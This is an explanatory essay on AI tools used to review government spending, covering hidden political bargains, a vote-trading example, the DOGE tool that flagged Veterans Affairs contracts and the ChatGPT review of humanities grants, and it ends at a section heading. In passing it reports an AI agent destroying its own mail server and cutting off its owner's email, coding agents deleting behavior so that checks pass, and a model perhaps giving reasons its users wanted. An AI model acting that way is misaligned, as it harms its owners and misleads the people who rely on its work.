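# AI Efficiency Reviews and the Political Bargains Inside Apparent Waste

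## Why spending that looks wasteful can be part of a bargain

Governments and large companies have begun using artificial intelligence (AI) to look for spending they could do without. Most of these systems are large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text that can judge a contract or grant application against an instruction. The practice became prominent in the United States in 2025 with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created to cut federal costs and which used an AI tool to mark Veterans Affairs contracts for cancellation. States then took up the idea. *Dispelling Myths of AI and Efficiency* (Chen, 2025), a brief for the research institute Data & Society, quotes Florida's governor on using AI "to uncover hidden waste" and argues that such plans misunderstand both what AI can do and what people need from government.

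The plans have since become more ambitious. The Department of Housing and Urban Development sends about $77 billion a year to grant recipients. In July 2026 its acting chief financial officer, Irving Dennis, told a Senate committee that the department does not know how recipients spend it. Dennis wants an AI tool to collect the invoice or contract behind every check a recipient writes to a vendor. According to FedScoop's *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* (2026), a pilot had covered ten recipients and the department aimed to launch by September 30.

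Much of what such tools find will be ordinary waste. But some items are in a budget because someone whose agreement mattered asked for them, and others because an organization wanted a reserve for a bad year. On paper, these can look like waste too. A few terms help distinguish these cases. An efficiency optimizer is a person, rule or AI system meant to find and remove spending that adds too little to a stated purpose. Apparent waste is an item that costs more than it adds to its stated purpose, whatever else it may do. A hidden compromise is an item that exists because it secured someone's consent, when nobody noted this in the record a reviewer reads.

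### Four causes of apparent waste

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, gives the official American definition of waste in *Understanding Waste in Federal Programs* (2024). Waste occurs when people spend public money "carelessly, extravagantly, or without adequate purpose". Carelessness and extravagance concern how people spend the money. Adequate purpose is harder to judge, because a contract or budget line usually lists one purpose but may serve several.

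The simplest cause of apparent waste is error or theft. One agency in GAO's examples spent more than $35 million over several years on software fines and unused licenses because it had lost track of what it had already bought. Fraud, which requires willful misrepresentation, is grouped with error here because the public gets nothing for the money in either case. There is some evidence that error is the larger part of the problem. *Active and passive waste in government spending* (Bandiera, Prat and Valletti, 2009) compared the prices that Italian public bodies paid for equivalent standardized goods. It divided the excess into active waste, which benefits the official who decides, and passive waste, which does not, and found that 83 percent was passive. Purchases of standardized goods are unlikely to conceal political favors, so the figure may not apply to whole budgets, but it is a good reason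 not to look for a secret bargain behind every overpriced purchase.

Sometimes an insider gains from an inefficiency and gives the organization nothing in return. GAO's *Understanding Abuse of Federal Resources* describes abuse of authority as misusing a position for personal gain. GAO has found senior officials who bypassed competitive hiring to appoint people, including a relative, without proper regard to their qualifications.

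Spending that looks wasteful can also be a side payment, which is a benefit given to a party in return for agreeing to something else. In legislatures, side payments often take the form of logrolling, or vote trading, in which each side supports a measure it does not want in order to get one it does. They can also be earmarks, which are funds a legislature directs to named local projects at a member's request. A side payment resembles a captured benefit closely enough that the category of active waste would cover both, but in exchange for a side payment, the other parties get the recipient's agreement.

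Finally, some apparent waste is a reserve against shocks. Organizational slack means resources beyond the payments needed to keep an organization's members cooperating, and theorists of the firm have argued over how much of it is useful. Redundancy means having two or more units that can do the same job, so that the job still gets done if one fails. In Project Syndicate's *False Economies*, the economist William Janeway argues that firms underinvest in buffer stocks and second suppliers because much of the benefit goes to others and arrives only when something breaks. Such items are the easiest to cut, and the pandemic exposed the supply chains of firms that had cut them.

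These causes call for different remedies. A column in Governing objects to lumping fraud, waste and abuse together because internal controls work against fraud, transparent management against abuse, and lean production methods against waste. None of those tools suits a side payment. Ending one means either negotiating with the person who received it or losing whatever that person agreed to in return.

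### A bill that passes only with a wasteful project

A small example shows how a bad project can be worth keeping. Three legislators vote by majority on a bill worth +6 to the first, −1 to the second and −1 to the third. Its net value is +4, but it fails because two of the three would lose by it. The first legislator then offers to add a local project in the second legislator's district. The project is worth 3 to the second legislator and nothing to the others. It costs 3.6, which the three districts split equally at 1.2 each.

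| Proposal | First | Second | Third | Total | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill alone | +6 | −1 | −1 | +4 | fails 1–2 |
| Project alone | −1.2 | +1.8 | −1.2 | −0.6 | fails 1–2 |
| Bill with project | +4.8 | +0.8 | −2.2 | +3.4 | passes 2–1 |

An auditor who judges the project alone is right that it wastes 0.6. But without the project, the second legislator votes no, the bill fails, and the three districts together lose 3.4.

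Weingast (1979), in *A Rational Choice Perspective on Congressional Norms*, modeled a legislature with this structure, in which each project benefits one district and all districts share the cost. The projects in the model, unlike the one here, are worth more than they cost, but a member who proposes one alone still loses the vote, so members have to build coalitions. The model also rules out direct payments between legislators, which would be cheaper than a project in the example here. If the first legislator could pay the second 1.5, the payoffs would be +4.5, +0.5 and −1, and nothing would be wasted. But paying a legislator for a vote is bribery, so the bargain uses a project, which is lawful but wastes 0.6.

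The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave vote trading its best-known defense. In *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*, they argue that letting people who care a great deal compensate people who hardly care can leave both groups much better off. Trading changes the result only when the minority feels more strongly than the majority, as the first legislator does.

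The third legislator is in neither group. This legislator's district would be at zero without a bill, but the deal takes it to −2.2, and more than half of that loss goes toward a project in somebody else's district. A guide to Buchanan's thought from Essential Scholars (2023) says that under any voting rule short of unanimity, some people will impose costs on others. A successful trade also doesn't guarantee an overall gain. If the bill were worth 1.5 to the first legislator instead of 6, and nothing else changed, the package would yield +0.3, +0.8 and −2.2. It would still pass, two votes to one, but the three districts together would be 1.1 worse off than if the legislature had done nothing. An optimizer that sank that bill by cutting its project would have left the three districts better off overall. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, lists logrolling among the inefficiencies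 of federal spending, which is a fair label for packages like this one.

The second legislator might also be bluffing. Suppose the bill is really worth +0.2 to this legislator, who pretends to oppose it. Holding out for the project brings the legislator 2, compared with 0.2 for being honest. The bill would have passed without the project, so the project is a captured benefit, although the budget line and the public speeches might be the same as if the opposition were real.

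So far, cutting the project has meant losing the bill, but the result changes if the bill has already passed and nobody can undo it, say because it paid for a bridge that now stands. Cutting the project then moves the payoffs back to +6, −1 and −1, and the total rises by 0.6, so the auditor's arithmetic is correct for this bill. The second legislator, however, will remember voting for a package worth +0.8 and ending up with −1. If legislators learn from this never to trade a vote for a promise, the next bill of this kind fails and the three districts lose 3.4, which is more than five such cuts would save. Legislatures have ways of guarding against this. *The Industrial Organization of Congress* (Weingast and Marshall, 1988) sets out how legislative institutions enforce bargains among members, much as contracts and company structures do in business. An outside reviewer with power to cancel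 single items could undo a bargain that those institutions were protecting.

### What an AI reviewer does with a budget

In a typical AI review, an operator gives a model a document, such as a contract, an invoice or a grant summary. The model follows a written instruction to check, for instance, whether the item directly serves the agency's mission. It labels the item "keep" or "cancel", perhaps with a sentence of explanation, and the operator moves on to the next document.

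Reviewing documents one at a time assumes that removing one item leaves all the others unchanged. Let V(S) be the value of putting forward a set of items S. The procedure treats V(S) as the sum of each item's benefit minus its cost, so removing an item changes the total only by that item's own balance. In the example, V(bill, project) is 3.4 and V(bill) is 0, because the bill fails without the project. The item-by-item method predicts a gain of 0.6 from removing the project, but the actual result is a loss of 3.4.

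People make the same mistake without AI, even when politics isn't involved. The Department of Homeland Security reported that ending contracts in 2025 could avoid $10.5 billion in costs. GAO's *DHS 2025 Contract Terminations*, published in September 2026, traced nearly $10 billion of that to 30 information-technology contracts running to 2034, but this was the most the department could have spent under them. The department still needed the equipment and services, and in fiscal year 2025 alone it committed over $1.7 billion to buying them through other government contracts.

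### Missing information and missing value

An AI reviewer can fail to respect a bargain because it has no information that one exists. A legislator may have promised a project in a corridor, leaving a file with only a description and a cost estimate. A capable model might suspect a deal from the project's location and date, but it could not confirm one from the file. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) runs into the same limit. The study simulates a language model that checks case files for SNAP, the main federal food-aid program, before the government pays. It assumes that the model would catch 80 percent of the kinds of error that are visible in the documents, but none of the income from jobs that applicants never disclosed. The second assumption would hold for any model, however good, that had only the case file. The remedy is to record bargains in a form that an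 outside reviewer can read, check and weigh.

The other failure can happen even when the file is complete. Even if the model has a transcript of the corridor conversation, its instruction is still to cancel any project that costs more than it is worth to its stated purpose. The project is still worth 3 and still costs 3.6, so the correct answer is still "cancel". The instruction is a proxy objective, a measurable target given to an optimizer in place of what its principals, the people it works for, really want. This instruction gives the second legislator's vote a value of zero, however complete the record is.

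There is a small parallel in software. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested AI coding agents, which edit programs on their own, on code that broke a project's rules. Every repair in Java, TypeScript and Python compiled. The remaining failures were Python repairs that satisfied a rule about how the program's layers fit together by deleting behavior the agents should have moved elsewhere, even though they had the code in front of them.

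It should be easy to test which failure a given reviewer has by adding a sentence about the bargain to the file and running the review again. If the label changes, the reviewer was missing information; otherwise, the problem is more likely its objective. The cause is harder to identify in real incidents. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an AI agent that destroyed its own mail server to protect a secret for someone other than its owner, which also cut off its owner's email. The paper compares this with the frame problem, an old problem in AI of specifying what an action changes and what it leaves alone. It is hard to tell from the outcome whether the agent didn't know that its owner would lose the server, or knew and gave that no weight.

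### Chesterton's fence

The usual advice to a reformer who might be missing something comes from "The Drift from Domesticity", an essay in G. K. Chesterton's 1929 collection *The Thing*. Chesterton imagines a fence or gate across a road. A modern reformer says, "I don't see the use of this; let us clear it away." A wiser reformer replies that anyone who can't see the use of it shouldn't remove it, and should go away and think. Someone built the fence, presumably for a reason, and we can't judge whether the reason was good until we know what it was.

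Chesterton allows the reformer to pull the fence down after finding that its purpose was bad, has become bad, or is no longer served, though people who cite the fence often leave this out. His principle requires the reformer to learn why the fence was built before judging it. A reviewer that labels a contract from a summary judges the contract before learning the reason for it.

The objection is that the principle can defend anything. It puts the whole burden of finding the fence's purpose on the reformer, while whoever profits from the fence can keep quiet and does better the more obscure its origin. If the purpose was a hidden compromise, the reformer may be unable to find it, since by definition nobody recorded it. Chesterton's own use of the rule is not reassuring, because he goes straight from the fence to the traditional household and tells people who do not see the use of that household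 that they had better preserve it. Age proves little, since the original reason may have been poor or may have lapsed decades ago. The premise that somebody had a reason is also weak for budgets, because Bandiera and colleagues found that a good deal of the excess benefits none of the people who decided on it.

A rule that protects whatever nobody understands also lets things pile up, even in very young institutions. Programmers who use AI coding agents keep files of standing instructions for them. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) cites earlier measurements showing that these files gain content and rarely shed it, although agents follow instructions less well as the instructions accumulate. In public spending, too, leaving the search for waste to chance can leave more of it undetected. *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy* trained a model on the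 budgets of Brazilian municipalities. In its simulations, model-directed audits could detect almost twice as many corrupt municipalities as the same number of random audits.

The three-legislator example suggests a less absolute rule than Chesterton's. Let p be the chance that cutting the project sinks the bill. Keeping the project yields 3.4 for certain. Cutting it yields 4 if the bill survives and 0 if it does not, or 4(1 − p) on average. The two are equal when p is 0.15. If p is lower, an optimizer should cut the project without knowing why it exists, which Chesterton would forbid. If p is higher, it should keep the project, even if the project is probably useless. Asking around first is most useful when p is near 0.15, where a definite answer would be worth about 0.5. When p is only 0.01, the same answer is worth about 0.03, and a reviewer with thousands of contracts could reasonably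 skip the question. This rule requires a fair estimate of p, and a reviewer that takes items one at a time in effect assumes that p is zero.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to test directly whether AI reviewers misread negotiated compromises. A simple test would give an AI reviewer budget items known to be concessions in a deal, along with similar items known to be waste, and count how often it cut each kind, with and without being told of the deal.

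The closest studies address related questions. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divide up social budgets for Spain and Germany, and notes that earlier research had examined models' budget decisions only indirectly. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compares six models' reasoning about Romanian bills with the bills' official explanatory memoranda. Those memoranda give the reasons a government is willing to publish, which seldom include side payments.

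Other researchers have used language models to simulate the bargaining itself. In *PoliticalSim* (2026), a government bureau simulated by one of the models often asked for more than twice the budget it needed to carry out a policy, and a simulated committee bargained it down. *Digital Pantheon* (2026), which simulates the forming of coalitions, criticizes an earlier system for not showing which party drove which clause. A test of AI reviewers would need that information as its answer key. Simulations that record it could supply the test items, though nobody seems to have asked a reviewer to find waste in the results.

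For now, the case has to rest on indirect evidence from AI reviews that became public, bargains whose history is known, and experiments on other tasks. *Fixed or Deleted?* reports one such experiment, in which coding agents working alone were asked to review code and fix any problems. They nearly always changed something, even when the code was clean. The paper suggests that the agents took the request as a sign that problems existed. Agents that instead received the results of an automatic checker stopped when it reported no problems, but their instructions were also different, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the checker from the effect of the wording.

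## The AI tool that marked Veterans Affairs contracts for cancellation

One of the first AI reviews of federal spending to become public took place at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics. In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for DOGE, wrote a program that used a language model to identify contracts the department could do without, which he called "munchable". ProPublica (2025), a nonprofit newsroom, obtained the code and the contracts it flagged, and showed them to half a dozen experts in AI and procurement. A companion article went through the instructions to the model piece by piece, so it is unusually easy to see how this review worked.

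### Thirty days to review every contract

President Trump signed the order behind the review on February 26, 2025. According to GAO, agencies had to go through their contracts and grants with their DOGE teams and end or change them where that would reduce spending or move money toward the administration's policies. They had 30 days. VA's press secretary said the department had 76,000 contracts, while Lavingia said it had 90,000. Even at the lower figure, VA would have had to review more than 2,500 contracts a day. Lavingia told ProPublica that nobody could do this by hand, and that it was not really possible with code either.

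VA had started canceling contracts before the order, and without the tool. On February 21, officials received a list of 1,049 contract actions and had less than 11 hours to review them, get approval from deputy under secretaries and report back. This comes from *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), the commentary site Bureaucracy Times' account of a later report by VA's inspector general. Several offices shared the work, but some did not finish, and VA advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations to go ahead anyway.

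Four days later the secretary, Doug Collins, announced nearly $2 billion in cancellations and said VA would stop paying consultants to make slides and write meeting minutes. Within two hours the acting under secretary for health identified more than 100 cuts that could damage clinical trials, cancer care and suicide prevention, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Spokesman-Review. A senior contracting official then halted every termination in progress. On March 5 the department tried again with a list of 585 contracts.

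Lavingia did not start work at VA until March 17, so many of the cuts that drew the loudest protests were chosen by people before his tool existed.

### How the tool judged a contract

Lavingia had nearly 15 years of software experience but no formal training in AI, and he had never worked in health care or government. He finished a first version of the tool on his second day, using AI to help write the code. The tool relied on an older OpenAI language model, which he said he had to use because VA already had a contract for it.

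The program gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. OpenAI had models that could take more than 50 times as much text. The opening pages of a VA contract contain little more than summary information, so the model often had to judge a service without reading its description.

The model processed each extract twice, both times starting with the same system prompt, a standing instruction that shapes how a model behaves. The prompt called for a short description of who held the contract, what they supplied and who benefited. It also included advice on which contracts to spare. The wording republished in the Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* exempts electronic medical records and health-care computing "directly supporting patient care".

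On the first pass, the model only had to copy out facts such as the contract number and total value. Advice about what to cancel was irrelevant at this stage, and experts told ProPublica that irrelevant instructions can confuse a model.

The model judged each contract in the second pass, using the same 10,000 characters and a list of tests. Lavingia wanted it to flag anything that did not directly support patient care, work that VA employees could do themselves, "soft services" and contracts related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). He also wanted it to consider whether prices were reasonable. Some of the guidance was detailed, including a list of tasks that VA could easily bring in-house. But the prompt did not define DEI, "core medical/benefits" or a necessary consultant, and it included no typical prices for comparison. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the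 University of Michigan, noticed that in one line Lavingia told the model to "distinguish" between two types of services without saying which to keep.

Most of the model's justifications relied on two of these tests. Nearly all included some form of the phrase "direct patient care", and a third gave as a reason that VA could do the work in-house. The DEI test flagged very few contracts, although ending DEI programs was a central policy of the administration. Procurement experts told ProPublica that such information was unlikely to appear in the first few pages of a contract.

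### What the model got wrong

On the first pass, the model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. In some cases the program had supplied an outdated version of the contract, and in others the model had copied an unrelated number from the page. The correct values were already in USAspending, the government's public spending database.

Eleven hundred contracts at $34 million each total about $37 billion. VA awarded nearly $67 billion in contracts in all of fiscal year 2024, according to *VA’s DOGE Cuts Sting and Will Reduce Efficiency*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. The comparison is loose because a contract's value can cover several years, but the total should still have made someone suspicious. Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected these errors. An inflated value would not by itself have made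 a contract munchable, but it could have made canceling the contract look more worthwhile to anyone reading the list.

The errors on the second pass are more relevant to bargains. One contract paid for the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to reposition patients. The model had entered "not found" in every field, so it had almost no information about the contract. It still labeled the contract munchable, because it had no evidence that the work involved "essential medical procedures or direct clinical support". The contract describes the lifts as critical safety devices for employees and patients.

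The tool marked contracts for cancellation when it could not identify their purpose. This reverses Chesterton's rule that a fence should not be removed until someone knows why it was built. A contract that served a hidden compromise would likely be marked for cancellation.

The model also flagged several contracts for internet service at VA offices. One justification was that the connection was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care" and that VA could probably provide it in-house. The exemption for health-care computing did not protect these contracts, presumably because ordinary internet service supports patient care only indirectly. The model also flagged a core part of VA's purchasing system. Lavingia's prompts did not specify which contracts the department needed to operate or which ones federal law required.

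In another case, the model wrote that certain services were "essential to ensuring accurate medical records and billing", but still classed them as administrative support and marked them for cancellation. More information would not have changed the result, because being essential in that way did not count under the test. The model's weakness may also have contributed, since ProPublica reports that it flagged many audit and compliance contracts despite instructions in the prompt.

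The insourcing test depended on whether VA could hire, which the contracts didn't show. The model flagged more than 500 contracts for work that Lavingia had listed as easy to bring in-house. But VA had a hiring freeze, as Lavingia acknowledged, and officials were aiming to cut about 80,000 jobs from a workforce of nearly 500,000. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, said that many of these services are cheaper to buy and that doing them in-house could take staff away from patients. Either ending such a contract or freezing hiring might be sensible, but doing both leaves nobody to do the work. A reviewer that takes contracts one at a time cannot detect this problem unless someone tells it about the freeze.

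### Corrections in one direction

Lavingia revised his prompt as he went. ProPublica found that the only clarifications he added in response to past errors addressed cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. He thought one passage probably came from a session in which somebody at DOGE had complained, "It's not being aggressive enough."

In a hypothetical review of 1,000 contracts, 100 are wasteful, and the first version of a prompt flags 60 of those along with 90 useful ones. The operator notices some of the missed waste and revises the prompt. The new version flags 80 wasteful contracts and 210 useful ones. An operator who looks only at missed waste sees an improvement from 60 to 80, but the share of flags that are correct has fallen from 40 percent to 28 percent.

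Nobody can do this calculation for the real tool from what ProPublica published, because it gave examples but no error rate for the verdicts. Brandon Roberts, who worked on the story, told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that the tool "made a ton of mistakes". The examples support his claim, but reporters looking for faults naturally pick the worst cases, and the tool may also have flagged a lot of real waste.

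Flagging too many contracts can reasonably be defended if a person checks every flag before anything happens. A wrong flag then takes a few minutes to check, while a missed one lets waste continue for years. On this view, Lavingia was right to err toward flagging. The defense fails if the reviewers have no time or apply the same test as the model.

### From the list to the cancellations

Lavingia said that he gave VA employees a list of contracts with the munchable ones at the top, and that no contract ended without human review. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, described several rounds of review by contracting experts and senior staff.

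*VA Shuffles Money from Canceled Contracts* (2025), a Military.com article, also quotes Kasperowicz on the department's standard. VA would keep contracts that directly supported veterans or provided services it could not perform itself. It would typically cancel those that were wasteful or duplicative, or that covered work its own staff could do. Lavingia's instructions to the model were similar. A human reviewer could catch a factual mistake about ceiling lifts, but this standard would have given the reviewer no more reason than the model's instructions did to spare a contract that existed because of a political bargain.

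Deadlines were also short, at least in the earlier rounds. According to Bureaucracy Times, they left staff too little time to properly use a VA questionnaire on whether a contract provided direct care, needed skills the department could not hire, or was merely administrative. An internal email from before Lavingia's arrival told staff to defend a contract in one sentence of no more than 255 characters, explaining why it was essential to the health system's statutory purposes or another critical mission. A manager who knew that a contract honored a promise to a member of Congress or a veterans' group was not asked about it and would have had little room to mention it.

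The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that VA had since canceled at least two dozen of them. One was for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments, and another was for analyzing blood samples for a research project. The tool may not have caused these cancellations, because officials were also choosing contracts by other means. VA employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. The evidence about how decisions were made is better for DOGE's ChatGPT review of humanities grants, which ended in a court ruling.

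VA reversed some mistakes. POGO notes that the department canceled suicide-prevention services in early March and restored them about a week later. But a reversal can come too late. Federal News Network's *VA cuts support work for new EHR after canceling hundreds of contracts* (2025) reports that VA ended contracts supporting its new electronic health record and later reversed some of these decisions, but many of the companies had already laid off staff.

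### What the inspector general found

In June 2025 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations. Government Executive's *Lawmakers demand review of VA’s AI-driven contract cuts* (2025) quotes them saying the use of AI added "an entire new level of unease" to the process.

The inspector general reported in September 2026 that VA had terminated 435 contract actions worth about $1.1 billion, out of 2,210 actions. The department had at first reported $120.9 billion (Oliverio, 2026, *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*), about 110 times as much. VA had either reinstated or never terminated the other 1,775 actions (Mordowanec, 2026, *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*). An action can be a single order under a larger contract, so in some cases VA ended only part of a contract.

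Careful reviewers may have saved some of the 1,775 contracts, but Bureaucracy Times gives a more ordinary explanation for many of them. In July 2025 VA told Congress that it had terminated, or was terminating, 1,667 contracts. The inspector general could confirm only 366, and VA later reinstated 17 of those. Most of the contracts the inspector general could not confirm as terminated were supply orders, for items such as wheelchair ramps and prosthetics, that had reached their normal end. A VA purchasing official told investigators that DOGE representatives "wanted to claim credit for any contracts that ended".

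The dollar figures were wrong because the officials who compiled the lists did not know contracting terminology and VA's tracking dashboard miscalculated contract values. One action that VA had told Congress was worth more than $21 billion was worth about $74 million. The AI model had similar trouble with contract values, but people and an ordinary dashboard made these errors.

The review also contains findings in the department's favor. *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* (Heckman, 2026) reports that contracting officers generally met the requirements for ending contracts despite severe deadlines. Of the 267 terminated contracts that had reached a settlement, 150 were settled at no cost to the government and the other 117 for about $10.6 million in total. Officials said the terminations had "no negative impact".

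The finding on compliance is weak evidence of whether the cuts were wise. Federal rules let the government end a contract for convenience whenever that is in its interest, so an officer can follow every step correctly and still end a useful service. The claim of no harm came from officials of the department that made the cuts. It may still be largely true, since VA had reversed some of the cuts that most alarmed its doctors, and a department with tens of thousands of contracts can probably lose a few hundred without much visible effect. But damage to medical research could take years to appear.

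The senators' question about AI is harder to answer. The Bureaucracy Times account of the review does not mention Lavingia's tool. Its totals do not separate the contracts the tool flagged from those officials picked in other ways, so they do not show how many of the campaign's 435 terminations came from the tool.

### Counting the savings

Canceling a contract saves what the agency would have gone on to spend, minus the cost of settling with the contractor and getting the same work done another way. VA's March 2025 press release on the 585 contracts valued them at about $1.8 billion but promised to redirect only about $900 million, because VA had already spent the rest.

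DOGE's web page, the Wall of Receipts, listed savings of $110 billion from contracts, grants and leases. In *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (August 2026), GAO found that DOGE had not used its stated method for most of the contract savings. For 96 percent of the grant savings, DOGE had not provided enough information for GAO to verify the method. The page listed $1.7 billion in savings from a Defense Health Agency computing contract that nobody had terminated or reduced. Of the 264 leases listed, 108 were already being terminated when DOGE was created. DOGE did not respond to the auditors' questions. Its count was unreliable, but GAO did find potential savings among the contracts it examined.

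The Department of Homeland Security ended all or part of 438 contracts in 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's report on GAO's September audit. The department released $249 million it had committed to those contracts, but it committed another $157 million for settlements and for the parts of the work that continued. The net reduction was $92 million, far below the department's savings estimate of $10.5 billion, which counted the most it could have spent on the contracts. The $92 million leaves out future purchases that the department may now never make, so the true saving is probably between the two figures.

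Even perfect accounting of this kind would leave out what is lost when a bargain is broken. In the example of the three legislators, an auditor could confirm every cent saved by canceling the local project, but no contract database would show that a bill failed without it.

### Looking for bargains among the flagged contracts

Government contracts sometimes carry preferences that groups have fought for in Congress. Federal law favors veteran-owned firms in VA purchasing, for instance, and agencies can set contracts aside so that only those firms can compete. The AbilityOne program directs federal purchases to nonprofits that employ people who are blind or have significant disabilities. An optimizer that evaluates only the service provided might classify a cleaning contract as overpriced, even though Congress intended it as a jobs program.

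Some of the firms that lost VA contracts belonged to a favored group, small businesses owned by veterans with service-related disabilities. Federal News Network found that VA had cut at least six such firms working on the new health record. Firms of this kind also held the great majority of the contracts in the February announcement, according to Talking Points Memo's *More On the Vets Contract Purge At the VA*. But officials made these early cancellations before Lavingia wrote his tool.

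No published account appears to identify a flagged contract that carried a negotiated preference. ProPublica's articles do not mention set-asides or AbilityOne. Anyone with the list of flagged contracts could look for set-asides by matching the contract numbers to federal procurement records.

A match would still be weak evidence of a bargain. A veteran-owned firm can win a contract in open competition, and a set-aside contract can be wasteful. Members of Congress may also have created the preference because they agreed with it, without trading votes. Canceling one contract still leaves the preference in place for VA's next purchase. Moving the work in-house threatens the preference more, because it leaves less work for the favored firms to compete for.

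In the VA case, an AI reviewer marked useful services for cancellation because it lacked information about their purpose or had no instructions to consider it. The same two faults would lead it to cut a hidden compromise, but there is no evidence here that it ever did. The case also gives some support to people who worry about the opposite danger, that wasteful contracts will be kept. VA staff often objected to cuts by saying that a contract was vital, and it would be a mistake to believe every such objection, since managers have their own reasons to protect their budgets.

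### What a stronger model would fix

Some of the tool's errors came from the limits of AI in 2025. A newer model could have read each contract in full and found the passage about ceiling lifts. It would have been much less likely to give 1,100 contracts the same value, and an AI agent, of the kind researchers now test on harder problems, could have looked up the correct amounts in USAspending. A newer model might also have handled the contradictions in the prompt better, or pointed them out to Lavingia before he ran it on thousands of documents.

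A better model might still have flagged the internet service. If the instruction is to flag whatever does not directly support patient care, an office internet connection arguably qualifies, and a model that follows instructions more faithfully might flag such contracts more consistently. A model with good judgment might instead infer that Lavingia did not want the department to lose its internet access. The outcome depends partly on how much freedom the operator gives the model to question its instructions.

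Changing the wording of the tool's instructions could have helped more than changing the model. When the Department of Homeland Security reviewed over 17,000 contracts in March 2025, its staff sorted them into "mission critical", "mission essential" and "other". According to GAO, "mission essential" includes contracts whose loss would affect appropriate enabling functions or duties set by law. Under a similar test, contracts for internet service and medical billing would have had a good chance of being kept. A contract that existed only to keep someone's agreement to a political bargain would still have been classed as "other", unless a law required it.

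Other faults lay outside the model. With a stronger model, the 30-day deadline and the hiring freeze would still have applied, and Lavingia could still have corrected it only when it flagged too little. A stronger model also could not have detected a promise that nobody wrote down, although it might have identified a contract as odd and generated a question about it.

It would also have had to deal with contractors who knew the test. Lavingia published his code in late March 2025, with what he said was Elon Musk's approval, and some VA contractors then wrote to him to ask how to keep their contracts from being cut. Publishing the code let outsiders find the tool's mistakes, which is a strong argument for doing so. But once contractors know that a reviewer is looking for "direct patient care", they have a strong incentive to put those words on the first page of the next contract, even if the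 work has little to do with patients.

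## The ChatGPT review of humanities grants and the court ruling against it

The presidential order behind the Veterans Affairs (VA) review also covered grants. At the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that pays for research, archives, exhibitions and public programs, two members of a DOGE team used ChatGPT to help choose which grants to end. Grantees sued, and the government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. It produced about 3,700 more after the judge ordered a fuller record. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) used these documents and sworn testimony to work out who decided what. That question remains open for the VA contracts.

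### How the endowment normally chose grants

Congress created the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) in 1965. Panels of scholars read each grant application, staff make a recommendation, and a council of private citizens reviews it and advises the chair, who decides. Adam Wolfson, a longtime official and twice the agency's acting chair, testified that chairs follow the council's advice more than 90 percent of the time.

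NEH almost never terminated a grant. Wolfson could recall only a couple of terminations in his about two decades at the agency, and the examples he remembered involved grantees who had broken the terms of their grants.

### One question for every grant

In early 2025 NEH staff rated every grant made since President Biden took office in January 2021 on how closely it was connected to DEI, environmental justice or "gender ideology". President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding all three. On March 12 Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from DOGE. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or evaluated grants before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "gay", and sorted the results into lists titled "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

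Fox then used ChatGPT to look for DEI in grants that the staff had rated "not applicable". For each one, Fox pasted in the short description from the staff's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The model had to begin with yes or no and give its reason in fewer than 120 characters, or about 20 words. Fox did not define DEI and was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Cavanaugh testified that the two did not look at the applications or the projects' websites.

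ChatGPT labeled as DEI the restoration of Albany's oldest Dutch colonial building, an edition of ancient Roman laws, and old recordings of Boston Pops concerts. It also applied the label to a history of how the plastics industry got cities to change their building codes, though the explanation in its output had nothing to do with diversity.

McMahon suggests that the model may have supplied reasons to end grants because it inferred that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted them. That is possible, but the wording of the question could explain much of the result by itself. Almost any work on history or culture relates "at all" to diversity or inclusion, and a 20-word answer leaves little room to express doubt.

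The model did not flag every grant. It cleared a West Texas program in which veterans and other residents discussed war literature, because the program "focuses on veterans", but it flagged a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans. Two grants cannot show how consistently the model made this distinction, but McMahon found hundreds of cases in which its only reason for flagging a project was that the project involved a particular race, sex or other protected trait.

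### From the answers to the termination notices

Fox copied ChatGPT's reasons word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and combined them with the staff's ratings to make the termination lists. The lists went to Michael McDonald, then the acting chair, who did not know that an AI had written the reasons. On April 1, 2025, McDonald replied that NEH had no justification for canceling a grant if the rationale showed no DEI component, but added, "it's your decision." Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected McDonald's recommendation. Fox sent out most of the notices the next day, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

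DOGE ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. It spared only about 40 of the grants awarded under Biden, including projects to publish the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. Judge McMahon counted 1,057 grants that DOGE ended because the review had tied them to DEI, and found that it ended the others because the Biden administration had awarded them.

McDonald's objection suggests that someone who knew the field could have caught many of the errors just by reading the spreadsheet. The human check failed because the person who noticed the mistakes had no power to correct them.

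### A test of ideology more than of efficiency

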